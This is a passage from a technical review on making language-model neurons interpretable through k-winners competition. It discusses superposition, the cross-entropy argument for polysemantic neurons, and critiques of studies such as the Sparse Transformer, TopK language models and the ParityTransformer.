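The residual stream in Korznikov and colleagues' model has 256 dimensions, while each of the model's five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons. Each neuron writes to the residual stream in its own direction, and at most 256 directions can be at right angles to one another. Many of these directions must therefore overlap, even if each neuron has a clear meaning. The overlap follows from the dimensions alone, but it is still a conjecture that the residual stream also carries important features that no MLP neuron represents.

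Attention in this model has no competition between units either. Korznikov and colleagues report circuits made up only of MLP neurons, and they test these circuits by setting other MLP neurons to zero while leaving attention in place. A circuit of 12 neurons may therefore depend on a lot of computation that isn't included in the neuron count.

Their results also show that some predictions have more than one route. For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to reproduce 96% of the probability that the full model gives to "mirror". But setting those three to zero still leaves about 90% of that probability. Even without the best 20 neurons, 62.5% remains. The other routes could run through attention or other MLP neurons, and these tests don't distinguish between the two. Repeating the tests with attention outputs replaced by their averages would help separate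 them.

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, apply the rule more widely, to the hidden states that pass from one layer to the next, but leave the last two layers free of competition. They measure a unit's selectivity by the entropy of its average activation across the vocabulary, which is low if the unit responds to only a few tokens. Entropy stays low in the competitive layers and rises sharply in the last two.

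The free layers also improve performance. The table gives validation perplexity for eight-layer models. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

| Layers without competition | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19.40 |
| 1 | 17.06 |
| 2 | 16.13 |
| All 8 | 14.67 |

Freeing two layers from competition closes about two thirds of the gap between the fully competitive model and the ordinary one. This fits the idea that the network does its less readable work in the layers where competition isn't forced. However, perplexity on Wikipedia text got worse, rising from 44.93 with no free layers to 71.23 with two. Entropy also rises in the later layers of the ordinary model, though more gradually, so some of the change probably has nothing to do with competition.

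The results show that units in the free layers are less selective, but not that these layers contain the features that earlier layers suppressed. One could test for those features by choosing concepts that no single unit in the competitive layers detects, and training probes to find them in the free layers. The probes would need to look for a direction across many units, since a single-unit probe could miss a feature that is spread across them.

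Gao and colleagues close more of these routes by applying their k-winners rule throughout the attention and MLP layers, including to the queries, keys and values. The rule keeps the quarter of activations with the largest magnitudes. It applies to what each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, but not to the stream itself.

A feature could also form gradually over several layers, so that no single layer contains all of it. Shi and colleagues discuss evidence from crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but read several layers at once. Some crosscoder features appear in most layers, and their directions drift from one layer to the next. This is consistent with several layers building a feature jointly, or with a feature forming early and becoming stronger later. The linear replacement test is a good way to distinguish the two. It suggested amplification for the list-depth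 coordinate, the only one it covered.

### Combinations of winners

Even if all the losing units are silent, the combination of winners can carry information. A rule that picks 8 of 8,192 neurons allows about 5 × 10²⁶ sets of winners. Some of those sets could have meanings that no member has alone, as in the earlier example where 16 units represent 120 items, one per pair.

Gao and colleagues found that in their weight-sparse models, the circuits for more complex tasks spread some concepts over several units that also have other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. They suggest that a little superposition across small groups of units may be useful to the network, or that much wider models would not need it.

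Their ablation method may also hide some of the sharing. They remove a unit from a circuit by fixing it at its average activation. A stricter test gives the unit a value taken from unrelated text, so that its usual variation still reaches the circuit. In early experiments, this test was much harder for their circuits to pass. Some units that seemed irrelevant to a task could therefore still interfere with it.

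For models with stronger competition, the idea that combinations of neurons carry separate meanings is mostly conjecture. A first test would compare a probe that uses the best single neuron with one that uses which neurons won, but not how strongly they fired. If the second probe does much better, the information is spread over several neurons, though each could still have its own meaning, as in the "living female soccer player" example.

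A causal test would activate one neuron while changing which others are active. If the neuron's effect on the output depends heavily on those other neurons, its label is incomplete. In a k-winners layer, activating one neuron can push another out, so the experimenter has to fix the set of winners by hand. When whole experts compete, their individual labels may also be incomplete, since a token's meaning might lie in the combination of experts that process it.

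### Activation size

The size of an activation can carry meaning. In Gao and colleagues' model, the list-depth coordinate takes three values, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. The label "inside a list" would not distinguish the last two. In another of their circuits, a neuron is positive for an opening double quotation mark and negative for a single one, and later layers use its sign to determine which mark closes the string.

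The list-depth mechanism predicts that the model will mistake some long nested lists for flat ones. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over the preceding text. If the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket, two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, and one bracket gives 0.05. But two brackets in 40 tokens also give 0.05, so a long nested list can look like a short flat one. The full model does fail on long nested lists, as do similarly capable ordinary models. This is strong evidence that the model uses the size of the activation, because the explanation correctly predicted behaviour outside the original task.

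The size of a neuron's activation can also matter when the neuron has a simple label. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined a neuron that fires mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights matter for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. The neuron has only one output, so it can pass on these distinctions only through the size of its activation. The study measured when each weight is active but not what it computes, so it doesn't show whether later layers use the distinctions.

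A direct test is to force every unit to take one of two values, off or on, and see whether the model can still do the task. Gao and colleagues did this by gradually turning each unit's response into a step function. Many circuits still worked, though the results were noisy. Larger models generally did better when the number of nonzero weights was held fixed.

With total model size fixed, however, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but units that were harder to reduce to two values. These units relied more on the exact size of their activations, which a researcher who measured only circuit size would miss.

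## Why a winning unit can still have several meanings

Even if competition worked perfectly, so that only one neuron in a layer fired at a time and no suppressed feature reached later layers, the neuron that fired could still represent several unrelated things. This possibility led Bricken and colleagues to conclude that changing a language model's architecture cannot make all of its neurons monosemantic.

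The researchers at first expected that a model without superposition would predict text much worse, but that even a poor model of this kind would be very useful for research. They tried several ways of forcing activations to be sparse during training, and went as far as models with one active neuron at a time. This removed superposition, yet individual neurons were still polysemantic. The paper describes these models only briefly and doesn't count their polysemantic neurons, so its case depends mostly on its argument for why neurons stay polysemantic.

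### The cross-entropy argument

The argument has four premises, of which Bricken and colleagues leave the second implicit:

1. If only one neuron is active at a time, features cannot be in superposition.
2. The layer has fewer neurons than there are features worth representing.
3. With such a shortage, a neuron that represents several features ambiguously often gives a lower cross-entropy loss than a neuron that represents one feature and ignores the others.
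4. Developers train language models to minimise cross-entropy.

If all four are true, training will tend to produce polysemantic neurons even where superposition is impossible.

Premise 1 depends on what counts as superposition. Shi and colleagues count features as superposed only if their directions overlap and a decoder can still read each one back. If a neuron has the same activation for features A and B, no decoder can use that neuron to tell them apart, so the neuron is polysemantic without superposition. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45°, rotating back recovered both, but here the layer has not kept the distinction between A and B.

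Bricken and colleagues support premise 3 by imagining a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Every input has exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token.

If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the token with certainty on the quarter of inputs with A, so it has no loss there. On the rest it cannot distinguish B, C and D, so its loss is ln 3. Its average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss because it halves the possibilities on every input, although it never identifies a feature with certainty.

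### What the loss rewards

The example is a case of a more general rule. The entropy H of a set of outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. If each feature determines its own next token, the lowest loss the model can reach is

loss = H(feature) − H(which unit fires)

Four equally likely features have an entropy of 1.386. A neuron that fires a quarter of the time has an entropy of 0.562, which leaves a loss of 0.824. A neuron that fires half the time has an entropy of 0.693, which leaves a loss of 0.693.

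Only the last term depends on how the network assigns features to units, and it is largest when every outcome is equally likely. Training therefore rewards an on/off neuron for firing on half the inputs. In a layer of m units with one winner, it rewards each unit for winning on 1/m of the inputs. The formula does not reward a unit for having a single meaning.

Breiman (1996), in *Some Properties of Splitting Criteria*, proved the same result for decision trees, which sort examples with yes/no questions. If entropy is the criterion for choosing questions, the ideal question splits the examples as evenly as possible. Breiman also proved that splitting a single class between the two answers never helps, so our neuron gains no advantage by firing on only some occurrences of a feature.

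Many splits can be almost equally good. In a small simulation with ten classes of random frequencies, Breiman found about 40 splits that put between 49% and 51% of the examples on one side. The loss would be nearly the same for all of them, so a neuron could easily end up with a set of features that have nothing in common.

The groupings in a language model are probably less arbitrary, because different features often predict the same token. Suppose features A and B both come before "the", C before "cat" and D before "dog". A neuron that fires for A and B gives a loss of 0.35, while one that fires for A and C gives 0.69. Training should therefore tend to group features with similar effects on the output.

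It isn't obvious whether such a neuron counts as polysemantic. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers use several related but non-equivalent criteria for having a single meaning. The neuron for A and B always predicts "the", so it has a single causal role, but the inputs that activate it may look unrelated.

### Common features, rare features and the number of units

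The result changes if one feature is much more common than the others. If A occurs on 70% of inputs and B, C and D on 10% each, a neuron that fires only for A gives a loss of 0.33, compared with 0.44 for one that fires for A and B. The loss is lower because the first neuron splits the inputs 70/30, which is closer to even than the second neuron's 80/20. When B, C and D are equally common, the neuron that fires only for A has the lower loss whenever A occurs on more than 40% of inputs.

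However, a neuron that fires for B, C and D but not for A also has a loss of 0.33. In a layer of two units with one winner, one unit would represent only the common feature, A, and the other would represent all the rare ones.

The same happens with more units. If five features have frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, the best arrangement for three units gives each of the two most common features its own unit and puts the other three together. In general, when m units compete for one place, the arrangement with the lowest loss gives every feature that occurs on at least 1/m of inputs its own unit. If such a feature shared its unit with another feature, that unit would win more than 1/m of the time and some other unit would win less often than that. Moving the other feature to the less-used unit would even out how often the units win and lower the loss.

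One of Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder features fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. This token makes up about 0.02% of the text. In a one-winner layer of 512 neurons, 1/m is about 0.2%, so the feature might have to share a neuron. With 8,192 neurons, 1/m is about 0.012%, so the feature would have its own neuron in the best arrangement. This is a rough guide, because features in real text can occur together.

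If there are as many units as features, every feature can have its own unit and the loss in this example falls to zero. The argument therefore applies to rare features when units are scarce. Bricken and colleagues call the architectural approach "fundamentally non-viable", but their example supports this only if a shortage of units is inevitable. A shortage may well be inevitable, since text contains a very large number of rare features. Even so, wide layers could make many neurons monosemantic, as suggested by Korznikov and colleagues' k-winners model, which was trained on cross-entropy with 8,192 neurons per layer. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) still consider it plausible that experts could become individually interpretable if a model had enough of them and activated few enough at a time.

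Toy networks trained on other objectives show a similar pattern. In one of Elhage and colleagues' experiments, every feature had its own neuron when features were present at least half the time. When they were present between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features still had their own neurons, but the next three shared two neurons. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) describes the underlying trade-off in allocating a limited number of neurons among features.

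### Less restrictive layers

Real layers are less restricted than a single on/off neuron, but this generally makes sharing more attractive.

**Several neurons can fire together.** Suppose one neuron fires for A and B, and another fires for A and C. Then A turns on both neurons, B only the first, C only the second, and D neither. Each feature produces a different pattern, so the loss can fall to zero. If one neuron fired only for A and the other only for B, the model couldn't distinguish C from D, and the loss would be 0.35.

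**Activations can vary in strength.** One neuron could represent four features, A, B, C and D, with activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If its activation is a, the i-th feature's token can have a score of 5(2ia − i²), which requires only one output weight and a fixed bias per token. An activation of 2 then gives the four tokens scores of 15, 20, 15 and 0, and softmax gives B's token a probability of 0.99. The average loss over all four features is about 0.01. A single winning neuron can therefore carry several distinguishable meanings, though training may not produce such a precise arrangement.

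**Other parts of the model provide context.** Suppose attention has already narrowed the feature to A or C in one case, and to B or D in another. A neuron that fires for both A and B resolves the remaining uncertainty in both cases, while a neuron that fires only for A helps only in the first. A person looking at the polysemantic neuron in isolation can't tell whether it means A or B, but the rest of the network has the context to distinguish them.

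### Why squared error behaves differently

Bricken and colleagues note that models trained on squared error don't necessarily have this problem. In the four-feature example, squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. Splitting the prediction evenly between two tokens gives an error of (½)² + (½)² = ½, and splitting it between three gives ⅔. The neuron that fires only for A therefore has an average error of ¾ × ⅔ = ½, the same as the neuron that fires for A and B.

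The table compares the two neurons as A becomes more common, with B, C and D always equally likely.

| Frequency of A | Cross-entropy, A alone | Cross-entropy, A and B | Squared error, A alone | Squared error, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 28% | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 70% | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

With squared error, a slight lead in frequency is enough for the pure neuron to win. This agrees with another of Breiman's results, that the best decision tree split under the Gini criterion, which equals squared error in this setting, always separates the most common class from all the others.

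The difference comes from how much each loss rewards partial information. Narrowing 100 equally likely tokens to 50 lowers cross-entropy by 0.69, as much as narrowing two to one. Squared error falls by only 0.01 in the first case and by 0.5 in the second. It mostly rewards certainty, which a pure neuron provides for its own feature.

Bricken and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on squared error, which avoids this problem but does not guarantee pure units. Even in the example, the features other than A remain mixed together. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) analyzed networks with sparse inputs mathematically and found that squared error can also reward superposition if several units can be active. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) traces polysemantic units in sparse autoencoders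 to features that often occur together. These features need not be correlated, since two independent features that are each present on 90% of inputs occur together on 81% of them.

### Engineering monosemantic neurons in toy models

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) also used squared error. It was the most detailed attempt to design monosemantic neurons before Bricken and colleagues' paper. The inputs were generated from 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, so eight were present on average. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of ReLU neurons had to recover the original values.

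Because they knew the true features, they could measure monosemanticity directly. They activated one feature at a time and divided each neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all 512 features. A neuron that responds with 3 to one feature, 1 to another and 0 to the rest scores 0.75. They counted a neuron as monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999.

With 1,024 neurons, changing the learning rate (the size of each training step) greatly changed the number of monosemantic neurons but not the final loss. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. So at least in this task, polysemantic neurons were not necessary for good performance, and training determined which solution the network reached.

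The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input before the ReLU, so a negative bias keeps weak inputs from activating the neuron. This helps because 512 features squeezed into 64 dimensions interfere with one another, and a weak input is probably interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases around −1 and let them decay towards zero until the neurons began to fire. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before. An L1 penalty on activations could produce similar results, but too strong a penalty hurt performance.

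Neither method makes neurons compete. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, which does, but the SoLU networks behaved so differently that the researchers stopped studying them without getting clear results.

Even the best networks kept a group of highly polysemantic neurons, about as many as the input had dimensions (33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64, and 130 for 128). Together they formed a nearly linear map that slightly raised each output in proportion to its feature's strength. This helped correct the estimates from the monosemantic neurons, which ignored weak signals.

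Adding neurons produced more monosemantic neurons and lowered the loss, though the loss hardly improved once there were about as many neurons as features. With 256 to 512 neurons, the networks that started with negative biases did slightly worse than the more polysemantic ones, and with more than 512 they did slightly better. This fits the idea that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons.

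But extra neurons require more computation. Jermyn and colleagues removed connections at random before training so they could use more neurons with the same amount of computation. Removing even a modest share of connections raised the loss so much that fully connected layers did better for the same computation. This is likely because a neuron with random connections receives only some of the 64 inputs, which makes it harder to distinguish its feature from interference. The result is therefore weak evidence about methods that learn which connections to keep, or about k-winners rules, which limit the number of active neurons instead.

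The finding that a model can be made more monosemantic without increasing its loss doesn't seem to generalise well. Bricken and colleagues, who include Jermyn, report that later experiments on more realistic tasks suggested that this result was specific to the original task. The wider evidence is mixed. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another that found a positive correlation between monosemanticity and model capacity.

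### Polysemanticity by chance

Features may share a neuron because the network has too few neurons. Lecomte and colleagues, in *Incidental polysemanticity*, describe how sharing can also arise from the random weights a network starts with, even when there are plenty of neurons.

When an autoencoder with n features and at least n hidden neurons is trained with squared error and an L1 penalty, the penalty shrinks each feature's small weights to zero while its larger ones grow, until a single neuron represents the feature. This winner-take-all process happens over the course of training instead of on each input. The neuron that starts with the strongest connection to a feature usually ends up representing it.

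Two features can, by chance, start out most strongly connected to the same neuron. With n features and m neurons, this happens to any given pair with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so we should expect about n²/(2m) such collisions. In about half of them, both features have weights of the same sign, so they interfere, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. In the other half, one feature makes the neuron's activation positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU at the output can separate the two, so the sharing causes no error for training to correct.

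This predicts about n²/4m polysemantic neurons. With 256 features, that is 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range matched the prediction fairly well. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature. Adding neurons is therefore a much less efficient way to fix chance collisions than to fix a shortage of neurons, where one per feature is enough.

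However, the setup makes it unusually easy for features to share a neuron. Each training input contains exactly one feature, so two features on the same neuron never occur together. If they occurred together with equal strength and opposite signs, their activations would cancel and the network would lose both. A reader of the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features could occur together. The researchers agreed that the result depends on features never occurring together, but considered this assumption fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely do.

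The hidden neurons in this network can also be negative, which lets two features share a neuron by having opposite signs. This is impossible after a ReLU, as in Korznikov and colleagues' k-winners layers. Two features there might still share a neuron if the context made clear which was present, a possibility that Lecomte and colleagues raised but did not test in these experiments. A later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, gives noise in the neurons' activity as another cause of incidental polysemanticity.

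Lecomte and colleagues suggest a possible repair: duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. Ideally, each copy would then take over one of the features. This could also help show why the features shared a neuron. If separating them lowers the loss, the network probably had too few neurons, whereas if the loss stays the same, the sharing was more likely an accident of training.

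## Language models with k-winner layers

Other groups have trained language models with hard competition despite Bricken and colleagues' argument. The best evidence that such competition makes neurons readable comes from Korznikov and colleagues.

### The Sparse Transformer

Their model, the Sparse Transformer, is a standard five-layer transformer apart from its MLP layers, which compute

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

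V_in and V_out serve the same purpose as W₁ and W₂ in an ordinary MLP layer. K is the number of winners. Each layer has M × 256 neurons, where M is the width multiplier and 256 is the width of the residual stream. With M = 32 and K = 8, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer (about 0.1%) can fire at each token.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven widths (M from 1 to 64) and five limits (K of 8, 16, 32, 64 or none). Each model trained on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers gave new random weights to any neuron that fired on fewer than 5 in a million tokens.

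Even so, 22.9% of neurons were dead in the widest model with K = 8. The researchers therefore ran their main tests with M = 32 and K = 8, which left only 3.5% of neurons dead.

### AutoInterp scores and controls

The table compares this model with three "dense" models, which have no limit on how many neurons fire. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
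|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the Sparse Transformer | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer (K = 8) | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The loss-matched model predicts text about as well as the Sparse Transformer but scores only 0.605, so the Sparse Transformer's neurons aren't simpler just because it has learned less. The width-matched model shows that extra neurons alone don't explain the difference either. Extra width helped the dense models somewhat, but the TopK rule added another 0.2.

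Neither control separates competition from sparsity. A model with an L1 penalty or fixed thresholds, tuned so that about eight neurons fire per layer, might score just as well. A k-winner model with random weights would also be a useful control, because several of the Sparse Transformer's neurons are tied to single words, such as "listen", "Today" and "being", like the high-scoring units in Heap and colleagues' random networks.

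A score of 0.866 also does not rule out second meanings. If the describing model never mistook a silent example for an active one, it would score 0.866 when the description fitted 73% of the active examples, because the average of 73% and 100% is about 86.6%. The other 27% could reflect a second meaning or cases that GPT-4o-mini misjudged.

The score comes from 100 of the model's 40,960 neurons. The interval reflects the choice of neurons but not variation between random seeds, because all 35 models share one seed. A gap of 0.2 is unlikely to depend on the seed, but only more training runs could confirm that.

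Korznikov and colleagues also charted 20 randomly chosen neurons and found a label for each. One neuron fires on "from" in phrases like "tired from playing", and another on "loud noise" and "loud bang". They wrote the labels themselves and knew which model the neurons came from, so this is weaker evidence than a blinded rating.

For some neurons, the output weights provide a separate check on the label. A neuron in the third layer fires most strongly on "lesson" in "learned a hard lesson", and its output weights favour "day" and "that", which fits because the stories often continue with "that day". This suggests that the label "a moral lesson" overstates the neuron's role, since it may only help to complete a stock phrase.

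### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

The circuit that predicts "eat" in the sentence about Jack has 11 neurons. Some in the first layer fire on "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to hunger or to a named character, and neurons in the last three layers promote "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to −5 times its activation, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. A neuron's activation can't be negative after a ReLU, so this puts the model in a state it never normally reaches. Setting the activation to zero would be a cleaner test.

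Of 16 prompts, 15 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons with a faithfulness of at least 0.95. The median size of those 15 circuits was 12 neurons. The table gives some of the results.

| Predicted word | Neurons needed | Share of the probability left without them |
|---|---|---|
| hug | 12 | 11% |
| treasure | 12 | 61% |
| table | 19 | 1% |
| door | 49 | 2% |
| paper | more than 50 | – |

In 9 of the 15 cases, removing the circuit cut the word's probability to a fifth or less of its original value. In the other six, which include the earlier "mirror" example, about a third or more remained. Before the removal, the model gave every target word a probability of at least 80%, and less predictable words may need larger circuits.

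As a control, Korznikov and colleagues removed 11 random neurons, which left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged. This control is too easy to pass. If they drew the neurons from the whole model, there was only about a one in ten chance that any of them fired during the ten-word prompt. Removing 11 random neurons that were active would be a better control.

The competition rule allows at most 40 active neurons per token, or 400 over ten tokens. Finding that 11 are enough is still informative, but the paper gives no dense circuits for comparison, so we don't know how many neurons a dense model would need. Ordinary models can also have fairly small circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. The tasks and methods differ, so the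 difference in neuron counts may have little to do with competition. Running the same circuit search on the dense models that Korznikov and colleagues have already released would show whether competition makes circuits smaller.

### Trading width against sparsity

Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the validation losses of all 35 models:

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Doubling the width multiplies the predicted loss by 2^(−0.038) = 0.974, a fall of 2.6%. Cutting the winners from 64 to 8 multiplies it by 8^0.015 = 1.032, a rise of 3.2%. To keep the loss constant while K falls by a factor of 8, M must grow by a factor of

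8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3

This factor ranges from about 1.9 to 3.0 across the confidence intervals for the two exponents. Korznikov and colleagues take it as a sign that highly sparse and interpretable transformers may not need to lose performance. They note that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, already expand their MLP layers by 8 to 64 times.

This seems too optimistic. An exponent of 0.015 is small, but the factor of 2.3 compares two models that both have strong competition. The penalty for introducing competition in the first place is larger, since the Sparse Transformer needs 8,192 neurons per layer to match a dense model with 1,024. A TopK layer also has to compute every neuron's activation to find the winners, whereas a mixture-of-experts model saves computation by skipping most of its neurons.

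The formula is also fairly rough. For M = 32 and K = 8, it predicts a loss of 1.441, but the actual loss is 1.466. That error is more than half of the predicted difference between 8 and 64 winners. The formula sets no lower limit on the loss, but even a perfect model can't predict every word, so the formula must fail at some width. Dead neurons may make it fail sooner. At K = 8, going from M = 32 to M = 64 doubles the number of neurons but raises the number of working ones by only about 60%.

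### Competition only during training

Ferrao and colleagues train self-ablating transformers, which have extra gating weights that score the neurons and attention units and let only the k highest-scoring ones through. The model computes its output both with and without this restriction, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. After training, the researchers discard the gates, which leaves an ordinary transformer with every neuron available.

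Eight language models with k-winner layers were trained on TinyStories, with k from 1 to 8. In the "local" version, each layer selects its own winners. In the "global" version, a first pass through the whole network determines the winners for every layer.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Self-ablating models |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in the circuit for indirect objects | 79 | 30–70 |
| Active units in a sparse autoencoder | 7.2 | 4.0–5.5 |
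| Mean explanation score | 0.41 | 0.46 (one model only) |
| Perplexity | 5.73 | 6.47–6.97 |
| L1 norm | 0.44 | 0.62–0.76 |

The circuit in the first row completes sentences such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to". An automatic method removes connections that have little effect on the output and counts the rest. All eight k-winner models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model, but stronger competition didn't reliably make them smaller. In the local version, the circuit had 36 connections at k = 8, 30 at k = 4, 54 at k = 2 and 36 at k = 1, where competition is strongest. The paper also doesn't report accuracy on the task, and a less accurate model could have fewer connections that matter.

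The explanation score, which is a simulation score, rose only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.46, and the researchers scored only one self-ablating model. They also applied Foote and colleagues' graph tool and found that neurons in the last four layers responded to fewer types of token than those in the ordinary model, with little or no reduction in the first four.

The method raises perplexity by 13% to 22% in the paper's table, which is a substantial loss for a modest gain in interpretability. However, the rise is given as no more than 20% in the results section, and according to the abstract, the method doesn't compromise language modelling.

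The paper's subtitle, *More Interpretability, Less Sparsity*, is misleading too. The introduction describes the L1 norm as a measure of activations, but the methods section defines it as a normalised sum of the model's weights. Multiplying every weight by 1.5 would raise the norm from 0.44 to 0.66 without making more neurons fire or adding connections. The higher norm therefore doesn't show that the models became less sparse in their activations or their connections.

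Half of the training objective uses the unrestricted model, so neurons that lose the competition can still become useful. The difference between the restricted and unrestricted losses would show how much the finished model depends on these neurons.

### Larger models

Takahashi and colleagues trained k-winner models with up to about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. In their largest model, 64 of 2,048 hidden units stay active in every layer except the last two. Perplexity rose 25%, from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, although they describe the benchmark differences as "just a few points".

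The perplexities are more trustworthy than the accuracies. In one of the paper's tables, a competitive model and the ordinary model have the same accuracy on all six benchmarks but different perplexities, which looks like a copying error.

The evidence that these models are interpretable is also weaker than it first appears. Units in the competitive layers have low token entropy, but so would units that respond to random sets of tokens. If each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary activated a random 64 of the 2,048 units, each unit would fire for about 1,000 unrelated tokens, and its entropy would still be well below that of a unit that fires for every token.

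A second measure, semantic entropy, is supposed to show whether a unit's strongest tokens are related. It measures how much similarity varies between pairs of those tokens, so a group of equally unrelated words would score as well as a group of synonyms.

The steering experiments give more direct evidence. Increasing the activation of a unit that responds to "work" made the model write about engines and a power plant, and doing the same to a unit for numbers produced a stream of number words. These units affect the output, but the researchers picked them for their low semantic entropy, so they aren't representative of the whole model.

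Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, put the competition before each MLP layer instead of inside it. Before each MLP, their largest ParityTransformer (1.3 billion parameters) compares the incoming vector with a fixed set of nearly perpendicular directions. It selects 16 of the 2,048 coordinate axes, then 32 of 32,768 further directions linked to those axes. The MLP receives only a weighted sum of the 48 selected directions, rescaled to the length of the original vector.

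The directions stay fixed during training. The model computes each direction from its index number, which avoids storing a huge matrix, and learns what to use it for. In early experiments, up to 90% of the units died. The researchers solved this by comparing each unit's score with its own running average and spread, which lets rare units win without forcing every unit to win equally often.

The ParityTransformer matched dense models on standard language tests, but Mack and colleagues estimate that training it costs 8 to 14 times as much. Its units scored 0.796 on AutoInterp, below the 0.859 and 0.891 of two kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on a dense model. They did slightly better than the autoencoders on probing and had almost no absorption, a fault in which a general unit fails to activate on some examples because a more specific unit activates instead.

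Changing the model's answers in three tasks also took fewer edits to the ParityTransformer's units than to autoencoder units. Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers counted edits, because one edit to the ParityTransformer can replace an active unit with another, while the same change to an autoencoder takes two.

Mack and colleagues split each ParityTransformer unit into two before testing it, one for positive activations and one for negative, and found that the two signs usually stand for unrelated things. Most of the original units were therefore polysemantic, as Lecomte and colleagues' theory of chance collisions would suggest. The Sparse Transformer avoids this particular problem because ReLU removes negative activations.

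Mack and colleagues argue that no hidden channel can reach the MLP because all of its input passes through the 48 chosen directions. This is an improvement on SoLU, but attention still reads the unrestricted residual stream, and combinations of winners or the sizes of their activations could carry further information. When the researchers put the bottleneck before attention instead, the loss was similar but the units were less interpretable.

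Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helped their weight-sparse models, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size. They usually kept at most a quarter of activations, about 250 times the share that the Sparse Transformer keeps. The best amount of competition probably depends on what else constrains the network.

*Spark Transformer* (2025) describes a larger model, based on Gemma-2 2B, that uses an approximate top-k rule in its MLP and attention layers to reduce computation rather than to improve interpretability. Testing models like this could show whether the Sparse Transformer's scores hold at a more useful scale.

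### How far this answers the theoretical objection

The Sparse Transformer is a counterexample to the strongest version of Bricken and colleagues' claim. It was trained with an ordinary language-modelling objective, and most of its sampled neurons have a recognisable main meaning. Architecture can therefore make neurons much more readable, even if some neurons still have second meanings.

The Sparse Transformer's firing rates also suggest that training did not simply merge rare features to make neurons fire equally often. Equal use would mean each neuron firing on about 0.1% of tokens, but the neuron for surprising objects fires on 0.45% and one for the phrase "made sure" fires on 0.01%. This evidence is tentative because the rule that equal use gives the lowest loss may not apply with eight winners and activations of varying strength.

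The objection also depends on a shortage of neurons. TinyStories uses a small vocabulary and simple plots, so 8,192 neurons per layer may be enough for most of its features. Ordinary text contains far more names, facts and technical terms. The ParityTransformer was trained on richer text, but the version that Mack and colleagues tested for interpretability had two extra training objectives, one of which rewarded accurate reconstruction, so its results don't show what cross-entropy alone would produce.

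Korznikov and colleagues report an AutoInterp score for only one of their 28 competitive models. Scoring the released models from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, with K fixed at 8, would be a more direct test of whether neurons take on more meanings when a layer has fewer of them, as the objection predicts. Training the same architecture on ordinary web text would then show how wide the layers must be to avoid a shortage of neurons.

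## Competition between experts

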